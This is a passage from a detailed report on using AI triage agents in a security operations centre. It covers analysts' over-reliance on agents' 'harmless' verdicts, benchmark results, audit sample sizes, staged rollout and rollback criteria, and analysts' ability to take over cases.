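| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows the clearest sign of over-reliance. Analysts who saw an attack wrongly labelled "harmless" missed it 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. Each person had one such email, so that is about 26 of 56 analysts against 9 of 52.

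The agent's "malicious" verdicts had much less influence. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept them without checking, and the aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one harmless email that the agent had labelled malicious, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that the trial found strong over-reliance on "harmless" verdicts and no clear evidence of over-reliance on "malicious" ones.

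Some of the extra agreement was sensible. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for good-faith work, depending on their speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified attack counted four times as much as a correctly identified harmless email. Under that scoring, an analyst should call an email malicious when the chance of an attack is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If she believes that the tool's harmless verdicts are right 95% of the time, she starts with a 5% chance of an attack and needs fairly strong evidence to pass 20%. In a real centre, a missed attack usually does far more harm than four false alarms, so the same reluctance to overrule a harmless verdict would be a mistake.

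Signal detection analysis supports the same conclusion. Its usual measure of sensitivity, d′, combines the share of attacks that people catch with the share of harmless cases they wrongly call attacks. On the emails the agent called harmless, d′ is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group. The analysts who saw the verdict were therefore nearly as good at telling attacks from harmless emails, but they required much more evidence before calling one an attack.

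Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the verdict. In the aware group's queue, the missed attack always came after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the control group's queue it could appear anywhere. The aware group may have been more tired when they reached it, or less alert because attacks had become rare. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono does not report those results for the planted errors.

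Planted errors also differ from real ones. Bono put them on emails that were easy enough for the agent to judge correctly. A real agent makes its mistakes on harder emails, which people working alone would probably also miss more than 17% of the time.

The trial is better known for its productivity figure: with the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Bono calculated this from the aware group's work on the flagged emails alone, on the assumption that the agent closes everything else. About four-fifths of the gain comes from not reading the emails that the agent calls harmless. The figure of 6.5 also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With precision and recall of 80%, the gain falls to 5.0, and if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%, it falls to 3.1. (Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious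 emails that the agent flags.)

A single session can't show how analysts behave after months of daily use, when they have seen the agent be right thousands of times. Bono also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which he says did not change the overall results.

### A worked example with 1,000 emails

Suppose users report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, close to the share in Bono's sample. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall would flag 118 emails, of which 94 would be attacks. It would call the other 882 harmless, but about 24 of those would be attacks. The centre has to decide who, if anyone, reads the 882.

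The calculation uses the time per email, which Bono's table gives in seconds, but the figures appear to be minutes. The aware group's figures are 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one. At those rates, five malicious and 20 harmless emails would take 50, close to the 50.5 the table gives for the "full corpus". Fifty minutes is plausible for a whole queue, whereas nobody could open an email's files and judge them in 1.8 seconds.

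| Who reads the 882 emails | Attacks caught, out of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the agent closes them | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| Analysts who do not see it | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |
| Analysts who do not see it, on a random tenth | 2 | 30 | 3.5 hours |

Bono recommends the first row, and Microsoft's product already works that way. He argues that people add little by reading these emails because they mostly agree with the agent. His argument is strongest for a team that can't read everything. The 118 flagged emails take about five hours to read and yield 83 attacks, while the other 882 take 27 hours and yield 13.

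But 13 is more than half of the 24 attacks that the agent missed, so Bono understates the benefit when he calls it minimal. His results also suggest another remedy, hiding the agent's verdict from analysts. They would then catch seven more attacks but spend eight more hours reading. Most of the extra work would come from 180 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, all 300 false alarms would take 50 hours to clear up, so reading all 882 emails without the verdict would take 85 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that is about $260 for each attack caught. If a centre loses more than this to the average missed attack and has the staff, it should have people read all the emails.

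The figure of 20 is probably optimistic because of the low-prevalence effect. One email in five was malicious in the control group's queue, compared with about one in 37 among the 882.

For most centres the last row is the best compromise. Catching two attacks hardly justifies the effort by itself, but the centre can also use the sample to estimate how many attacks the agent is closing. If a centre handled 1,000 such emails a week and the agent's misses doubled, analysts would find about four attacks a week in the sample instead of two, and within about a month the centre could be fairly sure that the increase was not due to chance.

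The centre should mix the sampled emails with the flagged ones and hide the agent's verdict on both. Analysts then read 206 emails, nearly half of them malicious, and can't guess which ones the agent has already classified as harmless. They also lose the agent's help on the flagged emails, although in Bono's trial that help improved their detection on such emails by only six points, which could be due to chance.

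### What practitioners fear

Over-reliance is also practitioners' biggest worry. Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees to rate five risks of language models, including invented facts, bias and data leaks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said.

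A SOC manager described how analysts might come to rely too much on a language model. They find that it works in their private lives, then start using it for security, where it also works. One day they skip the review because that is easier, then they skip it again, and gradually the model makes more of the decisions, although nobody decided that it should. Bono's single session could not detect this drift, and a centre that tests its analysts only in the first month would also miss it.

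The interviewees blamed over-reliance more on people than on the technology. They mentioned inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion and persuasive but wrong explanations, and some thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. A few admitted that they don't always check the output. The true number may be higher because, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to overstate how carefully they work. The ratings are weak evidence of how often over-reliance happens, because they reflect what practitioners fear and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves.

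A majority wanted language models to risk false alarms rather than missed threats, and to leave the final check to people. Bono's results partly support this, since his analysts seemed to judge "malicious" verdicts more independently than "harmless" ones. The approach would work only up to a point, because false alarms also lead people to rely on the tool too little.

### Whether expertise protects people

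Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of it or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

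This is encouraging for SOCs, but experts can still be badly misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were doing a task from their own job, but no patient was at risk.

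A smaller study found that an AI's false positives swayed inexperienced readers but found no effect on very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which an AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times, though 30 ratings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on them.

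In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their average error fell. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. The reverse happened 29 times.

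The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. But such estimates vary a good deal anyway, and the experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some estimates might have crossed the threshold by chance.

The effect of time pressure is the most relevant result for a busy SOC. Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Experts gave in to wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points when the countdown was running, compared with 19 otherwise. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Experts with more experience gave it less weight than those with less experience.

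The West Point study suggests that training may protect against following wrong advice. Cadets and civilians decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right in the total. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

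The gap may be due to cadets' training in AI and in making decisions under pressure, but the groups also differed in other ways. Cadets did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52% for civilians) and took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022. People were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. The experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they overlook what a tool fails to flag, and the latter is the greater worry in a SOC.

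In Bono's study, analysts with less than a year's experience detected 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than the others. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported emails. Practice at the particular task seems to matter more than seniority, so a centre shouldn't exempt its senior staff from the test.

### When analysts reject good advice

Disuse gets less attention than over-reliance but can be more common. In the West Point study, cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong AI advice, but they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1% for civilians. Some participants may have made this mistake because they were sure of their own answer, not because they distrusted the AI.

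Trusting a tool too little can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

Bono's figures also show disuse, since the aware group rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts. In the example with 1,000 emails, analysts would dismiss about 11 of the 94 attacks the agent flagged, as many as they would miss by believing its wrong harmless verdicts. The control group missed even more of the same emails, so the verdicts did not cause these dismissals, but the analysts would have caught all 11 by trusting the agent.

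The analysts would miss those 11 attacks while removing about 11 of the 24 false alarms among the flagged emails, which is a bad result when a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. The centre would do better to let the agent quarantine every flagged email immediately and have analysts release one only when they have specific evidence that it is harmless, such as confirmation from the sender. Quarantine suits a human on the loop because it is easy to reverse and usually delays only a single message.

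The result also affects how a centre should interpret a low acceptance rate. Frequent rejections are a good sign only if the rejected verdicts are mostly wrong, though a manager may take them as proof that analysts think for themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

The best-known remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they could first form their own hypothesis. The remedy is only partial, though. In Chanda's study, physicians answered first and still gave up 35% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

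Having people give their own answer before they see the tool's can also make their results worse. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 American doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher, which probably was not chance. The AI alone scored higher than either group, though not significantly so. If the tool is usually better than the person, anything that makes people hold on to their own answers can lower the average result, even if it protects them from the tool's mistakes. The trial did not measure that protection separately.

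Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards the doctor's answer when the doctor entered it first. A centre that asks analysts to decide first should therefore keep their answers from the agent until it has finished its own investigation, so that its agreement can count as confirmation.

An analyst who decides before seeing the agent's verdict takes as long as one working without the agent. The illustrative centre has time for this on its 118 flagged alerts, but not on the 1,882 that the agent closes. Deciding first makes most sense when the decision has serious consequences, such as isolating the payment server. For closed alerts, blind review of a sample gives the same independence in the time the centre has available.

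Telling people how accurate the tool is does not seem to be enough. Bono's aware group knew that one in 20 harmless verdicts was wrong, and nearly half of them still missed the planted error. General assurances can even do harm. West Point cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues had assigned these descriptions at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, and the label would have made wrong advice more persuasive along with right advice. They nevertheless interpret the effect as well-founded confidence. A track record for each type of alert is more useful because analysts can see where to be careful.

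Many safeguards are also little used in practice. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed suggested awareness training and automated checks against over-reliance, but mostly as ideas for the future. Some centres have experienced colleagues cross-check the model's output. This helps only if the colleague judges the output independently, as in two-person approval, and if somebody measures whether the cross-check catches errors.

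### A test for twelve analysts

The illustrative centre could plant one missed attack per analyst per week. The software would copy an old, confirmed attack, change the names and addresses, and place it among the closed alerts that the analyst is auditing. In a random half of these cases, the analyst sees the agent's false "harmless" verdict and its rationale, and in the rest she sees only the evidence. Each case should appear in both forms, to different analysts, so that any difference in results isn't due to one form having harder cases.

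After ten weeks the centre has 120 decisions, 60 of each kind. If its analysts behaved like Bono's, they would miss about 28 attacks with the verdict and 10 without it. The estimated difference would be 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points, which is enough to show that the verdict is misleading people. Establishing a difference of ten points would take about 530 decisions, or 44 weeks. The margins would be somewhat wider in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

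To test for disuse, where analysts trust the tool too little, the centre can plant a separate set of attacks that the agent has correctly flagged and count how often analysts dismiss them, again showing the verdict for only half. It should also plant a few harmless alerts that the agent wrongly flags as attacks, or analysts will learn that every test case is an attack.

The shift leader has to know which cases are planted, so that nobody locks a real account or phones Weber at night about a two-year-old attack. Analysts should know that tests take place but not when, and hear the result soon after each one. The planted errors have to stay rare. In Dratsch's experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and analysts who met that many errors at work would soon stop trusting the agent, with good reason.

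Managers should see results for the team, not for individuals. An analyst who fears a bad score for accepting a false verdict can protect herself by rejecting more verdicts, so individual scores could turn over-reliance on the tool into disuse.

The centre should repeat the test after every major update of the agent, even one that makes it more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. An agent that misses six attacks in 1,000 emails instead of 24 is clearly better, but if analysts stop looking for those six, their review of closed emails no longer protects anyone. Without planted cases, the centre would not discover this until a real attack got through.

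## Introducing the tool in stages in a working centre

A centre can introduce an agent in four stages. It gives the agent a little power to act, measures the results, and expands that power only for the kinds of alert where the results are good.

| Stage | What the agent does | What analysts do | What the centre can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Investigates live alerts and records verdicts that nobody sees yet | Work as before | How often the agent and an independent analyst disagree |
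| Drafting for review | Writes a report with a verdict and a suggested action | Check the report and decide | How much of the report analysts keep, and how long checking takes |
| Acting with approval | Proposes a lock, an isolation or a closure | Approve or refuse (human in the loop) | How many proposals are wrong, and whether analysts notice |
| Acting alone on narrow classes | Carries out listed actions on listed types of alert | Review completed actions and audit closures | Reversed actions, reopened cases and missed attacks |

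Silent running gives the cleanest comparison between the agent and the analysts, because the analysts decide without knowing the agent's verdict. Once they can see the verdict, their agreement may mean that the agent was right or only that they followed it.

At the drafting stage, a person still decides about every alert she opens, but the illustrative centre's analysts can open only 432 of their 2,000 daily alerts. If they start with the ones the agent flags, the agent already determines which alerts nobody reads. The centre therefore has to audit unread alerts from the second stage on, before the agent formally closes any.

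Going slowly also carries a risk, because each day the tool runs silently may leave unread about 15 real alerts that it would have brought to the analysts' attention. A short silent run is therefore reasonable where the tool would sort alerts that nobody reads now, but the centre should wait for stronger evidence before letting it replace a check that a person makes.

### What accuracy tests can tell a buyer

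Tests of triage agents in 2026 had very different results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had to search the logs themselves. Five common designs, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated self-checking, missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts, and the simplest design missed the fewest.

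The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30% when at least one search found something. Across all five designs, 18% of the alerts that agents dismissed after finding no records were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample. These investigations therefore did nothing to separate attacks from harmless alerts.

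Having the agent review its own answers made it less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. The agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

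Replacing the model changed the results again. On 300 of the alerts, the same design caught 93% of attacks with Qwen3.5 9B, 61% with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. A centre that changes the model inside its agent should therefore treat the changed agent as a new tool.

Amazon Web Services built *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) by replaying 129 patterns from its own incident records in test cloud accounts, which produced 794 test cases. The paper's agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and correctly rejected 73% of the false alarms. The table applies these error rates to the illustrative centre's 2,000 alerts.

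| Agent | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts passed on | Alerts for analysts per day at the illustrative centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five common designs | 40% | 0.1% | 14 |
| Redesigned agent of Tsegai and colleagues | 3.1% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% | 27% | 546 |

The last two agents miss almost the same share of attacks, but Amazon's would pass on more alerts than the centre's twelve analysts can examine. Amazon's agent isn't necessarily worse, because the two tests used different alerts and the false alarms in its test were designed to look suspicious. Begimher and colleagues compare it with experienced analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks, but that figure comes from general operational data rather than the same cases.

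The agent's performance also varies by type of alert, which the averages don't show. Amazon's agent rejected 83% of the false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files, where it had fewer logs to search. It could be ready to act alone on one type and still need a person for the other.

Published tests also go out of date. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), the best of 11 models answered every question correctly in only 8 of 25 incident investigations. The strongest models tested were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which several newer generations have since overtaken. The result is a poor guide to what a current model can do, but it supports the paper's argument for testing before adoption.

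Figures from working centres are rarer and harder to interpret. The security software company Elastic reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that its agents' verdicts matched its analysts' closing reasons 60% of the time at first and 92% later. The company did not change the model but gave the agents more context: instructions for each detection rule, staff records, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. Before the change, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries.

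The improvement may well be real, but the 92% figure measures agreement with analysts who can see the verdict before they close the case. Analysts can also accept the verdict with one click, and the agents later treat the closing reason as correct, so an accepted mistake could become evidence for repeating it. In Elastic's example, a rule fired 50 times, and 48 of the alerts were false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would match 96% of correct closing reasons for that rule and miss both attacks.

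### How many clean audits are enough

A centre needs its own measurements, and missed attacks are the hardest thing to measure. The term "miss rate" can refer to two figures. The illustrative tool closes one of the 20 real alerts each day, so it misses 5% of attacks. It closes 1,882 alerts a day in total, so 1 in 1,882 of its closures is a missed attack. Auditing a random sample of closures measures the second figure.

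Suppose that the true share of closures hiding an attack is p. The chance that n randomly chosen closures are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an analyst audits 300 closures and finds no missed attack, the centre can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 closures are missed attacks. This approximation is good for samples of 30 or more.

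A small test is weak evidence of how well an agent works. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that scored perfectly on six invented alerts, four of which were attacks. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

The illustrative centre can audit 38 closures a day, about 2% of the total, which takes just over six hours of analysts' time. The table shows how long the centre needs for different limits.

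| Limit on closures that hide an attack | Clean audits needed | Days at 38 a day | Chance that the illustrative tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 | 85% |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 39 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 79 | 20% |

The first limit gives almost no protection here, because only 1% of this centre's alerts are real and a tool that closed every alert unread would just about meet it. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is stricter, but would still allow the tool to miss nearly two of the 20 attacks each day, or 9%.

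The last column shows a different problem, which is that the centre would reject an acceptable tool four times out of five. The tool's true miss rate of 1 in 1,882 is well within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 closures contain 1.6 missed attacks on average, so a sample with none is unlikely. The centre could allow a few misses and audit more closures. With about 10,500 audits and up to five misses, it could still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the tool would pass only half the time, and the audit would take nine months.

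The centre has to fix the number of audits and permitted misses in advance, because starting again after each failure raises the chance that a tool passes by luck. A tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every missed attack. If they overlook 17%, as analysts working without the agent's verdict did in the Microsoft trial, the centre needs about 3,600 clean audits instead of 3,000. If they see the verdict and overlook 46%, the centre needs about 5,600.

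The right limit depends on the cost of a missed alert. An audit costs this centre $10 in analyst time, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 makes sense if a missed alert costs about $10,000 on average. The centre also has to apply the limit separately to each type of alert that the agent will close alone. For a type with 100 closures a day, auditing all of them produces 3,000 results in a month. For a type with two closures a day, getting that many results would take four years, so people should keep reading those alerts.

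### Planted attacks and weighted samples

Testing the agent with planted attacks is faster, because the centre knows in advance which alerts are real. The test measures the share of attacks the agent misses. The illustrative centre could replay 60 past attacks and accept the agent if it misses no more than six. An agent that misses 5% of attacks would pass about 97% of the time, and one that misses 20% would pass only 3%. Preparing the cases takes work, but nobody has to spend 500 hours auditing closures.

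Amazon's method is a useful model for preparing test cases. Begimher and colleagues rebuilt the environment of a past incident, carried out the attack from a separate account and recorded which evidence an investigator should find. A language model then varied details such as names, regions and timing, and security engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence. A centre should also vary harmless cases, because an agent that flags everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

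The agent must not be able to look up the answer. If it can search old tickets, as Elastic's agent can, it may find the original incident and copy the verdict. Jajodia and colleagues faced a similar problem with published training exercises, which a model might have memorised, so they reworded the descriptions, removed company names and renamed the files.

Planted attacks only cover techniques that the centre has thought of, so the centre still needs to audit real closures. It can find more missed attacks by auditing risky closures more often, which is called risk-weighted sampling. Risky closures include those that involve an administrator's account, those for a type of alert that the agent has rarely handled and, given the results of Tsegai and colleagues, those where searches returned nothing.

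Suppose 182 of the 1,882 daily closures carry such a warning sign, and 80% of the missed attacks are among them. If the centre picks its 38 audits at random, it finds a missed attack about every 50 days. If it picks 28 from those 182 and 10 from the rest, it finds one about every eight days.

The weighted sample would overstate the tool's error rate, because it concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. To correct for this, the centre would have to count each risky closure in the sample as 6.5 closures and each of the others as 170. It is simpler to keep the 38 random audits for measuring the error rate and use other hours to search for misses. The centre has 52 spare hours a day, which is enough for the random audits, which take about six, and for reading all 182 risky closures, which takes another 30.

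### What happened when a university's analysts used drafts

The university study by Banstola and colleagues shows how a drafting stage can develop. The researchers first used their read-only agent on their own tickets. Once they were comfortable relying on it, they offered it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced enough to notice its mistakes. These analysts had all worked there for at least six months and could choose whether to use the agent.

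Hardly anyone used the agent for the first four weeks. It summarised in its own words what each outside service had returned, and the analysts wouldn't accept these summaries even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so on 28 May 2026 the researchers changed the agent to open the page behind each lookup and add a screenshot of it to the draft.

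Analysts can trust a screenshot of a lookup more quickly than a sentence about it, because the language model could invent the sentence but couldn't produce the image. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the analyst's filed report rose from 50% to 97%. A similarity of 50% is typical when the analyst writes the report from scratch.

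Only three tickets predate the screenshots, so the comparison of scores is very weak. The rise in use is stronger evidence, as analysts brought the agent three tickets in the four weeks before the screenshots and 105 in the nine weeks after. But analysts were also getting used to the tool, and the researchers improved the report's layout in July, both of which may also have increased use. A genuine screenshot also doesn't prove that the agent looked up the right thing.

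Across all 108 tickets, analysts kept the agent's text more often than its verdict (91% against 67%). They usually accepted a draft almost whole or wrote their own. Even when they deleted the recommended action, they often left the investigation almost unchanged. On 26 tickets they deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty and closed the case as benign.

Many of those deletions were reasonable, since the analysts knew about harmless student activity that the agent couldn't look up. But the filed reports no longer show that the agent was unsure, so a centre that uses old reports to test or instruct an agent should also keep the original drafts.

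The counts suggest which power the agent might have been ready for.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analysts reached the same verdict | Analysts struck out the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

The analysts agreed with all 38 benign verdicts, but this is weak evidence for letting the tool close alerts. Even if the analysts were right every time and judged independently, 38 cases without an error can only rule out an error rate above about 8%. The real uncertainty is greater because they had read the drafts first and chosen which tickets to bring. Acting on malicious verdicts would have been premature. The analysts struck out ten of the 30 recommendations attached to those verdicts, only two of them because somebody had already taken the action.

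The agent probably saved time, but the evidence is rough. Three analysts handled 100 of the tickets. The first had a median time of 9.9 minutes per ticket and estimated that the work takes 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The second had a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated about 15 by hand. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, and nobody timed comparable tickets without the agent.

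Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, and they kept more of the drafts when they did. The median similarity between draft and final text was 98% with their own instructions, 70% with the original ones and 94% with the researchers' revised version, which changed only the layout. Letting analysts rewrite the instructions suits the drafting stage. Before an agent acts alone, however, the centre should lock the instructions that affect its investigation, because testing one version gives little evidence of how another will perform.

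By the last four weeks, analysts were using the agent on 48% of the centre's tickets. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This adoption is encouraging, but it also means analysts can come to rely on the agent routinely before anyone has independently measured its accuracy.

### Adoption at two companies

Use varied more between analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), the field study mentioned earlier, examined the queries they sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. One of the 45 analysts sent about 600 of the 3,090 queries, while 34 were light users. Thirteen stopped within two months, three of them after wrong answers or other frustrations. A pilot that reports only the total number of queries would not show how use differed between analysts or how many stopped.

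Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to decide for themselves. The low share may also reflect the model's lack of access to the company's security systems, which left it poorly placed to give a verdict. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or saved time. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved in the study, plans to examine two years of data next.

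A tool can fail before its accuracy becomes the main issue. In another embedded study, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (April 2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two researchers in a multinational company's SOC for six months, with 18 participants. One of their tools wrote log searches. The first version relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website and couldn't read the alert, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts found that it disrupted their work.

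The researchers added a field for logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own cases. Analysts then used the tool more and reported fewer disruptions. Another tool, meant to find computers missing from the security system, never got permission to query internal systems by itself, so analysts had to enter the data by hand. A centre should therefore request such permissions well before the stage that needs them. The study did not measure performance under controlled conditions, and its only evidence of time saved is what analysts reported.

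### When to move up

A centre can gather evidence about containment much faster than evidence about closures. When an agent proposes to lock an account, an analyst can usually find out within the hour whether the proposal was right. The illustrative centre gets 98 unusual-login alerts a day, so it can check about 300 proposed locks in three days. If 12 are right, the true share of correct proposals is probably between 2% and 7%. If a wrong lock costs $200 and a fast, correct one saves $20,000, as with the laptop, the threshold for locking is a 1% chance that the proposal is right. Even this low success rate therefore justifies locking ordinary accounts at once.

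Three days would still be too short, because they might not include a weekend, a month-end backup or a large software update. The criteria below are suggestions for the illustrative centre, and no study has tested them.

| Next stage | What the centre requires first |
|---|---|
| Drafting for review | At most six of 60 planted attacks missed, and a silent run of at least two weeks that includes the end of a month |
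| Acting with approval | Technical limits in place, a tested way to reverse the action, and evidence that analysts notice planted mistakes |
| Acting alone to contain | A share of correct proposals clearly above the action's cost threshold, from at least a month with approval |
| Acting alone to close one type of alert | Enough blind audits to meet the limit for that type, and a planted-attack test for the same type |

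Each increase in automation should cover one action and one type of alert. The leader who signs the list of permitted actions should approve each addition.

### When to move back

The centre has to know how many mistakes to expect before it can recognise a problem. At the illustrative centre, about 25 of every 100 isolations after encryption alerts are wrong, and analysts should reverse them. If the true error rate hasn't changed, more than 35 reversals in 100 isolations would occur only about 1% of the time.

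| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 35 of the last 100 isolations reversed | Isolations need approval again |
| Four missed attacks in 50 days of random audits, where one is normal | Analysts read the affected types of alert again |
| A reopened case that turns out to be an attack | Find the cause, and move the type back if the same mistake could recur |
| A new model, instruction or data source | The new version runs silently beside the old one |
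| New software, a merged network or a changed detection rule | Affected types of alert return to approval |

A fall in reversals isn't always reassuring, because analysts may simply have stopped checking.

When the model changes, the centre can save time by running the old and new versions on the same alerts and having people examine only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 2% of the 2,000 daily alerts, people have 40 cases to examine, which is less than seven hours of work. Comparing only the error totals can miss such disagreements. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B made the same number of each kind of error on 300 alerts but disagreed on two of them. Examining disagreements won't uncover mistakes that both versions make, so the centre should also repeat the planted attacks.

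A vendor may also change a hosted model without telling its customers. The contract should require notice, and the centre can replay its 60 planted attacks every night. If the new model misses 20% of attacks instead of 5%, the first night's replay would almost certainly show it.

The shift leader should be able to move the agent back to an earlier stage immediately, without the approval that a step up requires. The centre also has to plan who will take over the agent's work. If the agent could no longer close any alerts, 1,882 more alerts a day would wait for analysts, who have time for about 300 of them. Where it can, the centre should move the agent back only for the affected alert types and let it keep sorting the rest. Alerts that nobody has time to read should stay marked as unread, so that a later investigation doesn't mistake them for ones that somebody judged harmless.

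## Keeping analysts able to take over

When an agent fails or reaches one of its limits during an attack, an analyst has to continue a case she didn't start. She needs to know what has happened on the network, what the agent has done about it, what it has ruled out, and what is still running, such as an unfinished search or a lock that will soon expire. If she had worked the case by hand, she would know most of this already.

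### Why taking over is hard

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. In Weber's case, an analyst might notice the 6 GB transfer, connect it with the strange login, and expect the intruder to try another account once Weber's is locked.

People who supervise a machine often lack situation awareness when it fails and are then slow to take over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge, helped people decide. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended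 heavily on how much control they had kept. The most likely cause of the loss was that they had stopped working through the information themselves and only received it. If so, giving an analyst more to read won't solve the problem unless she also has to do something with it.

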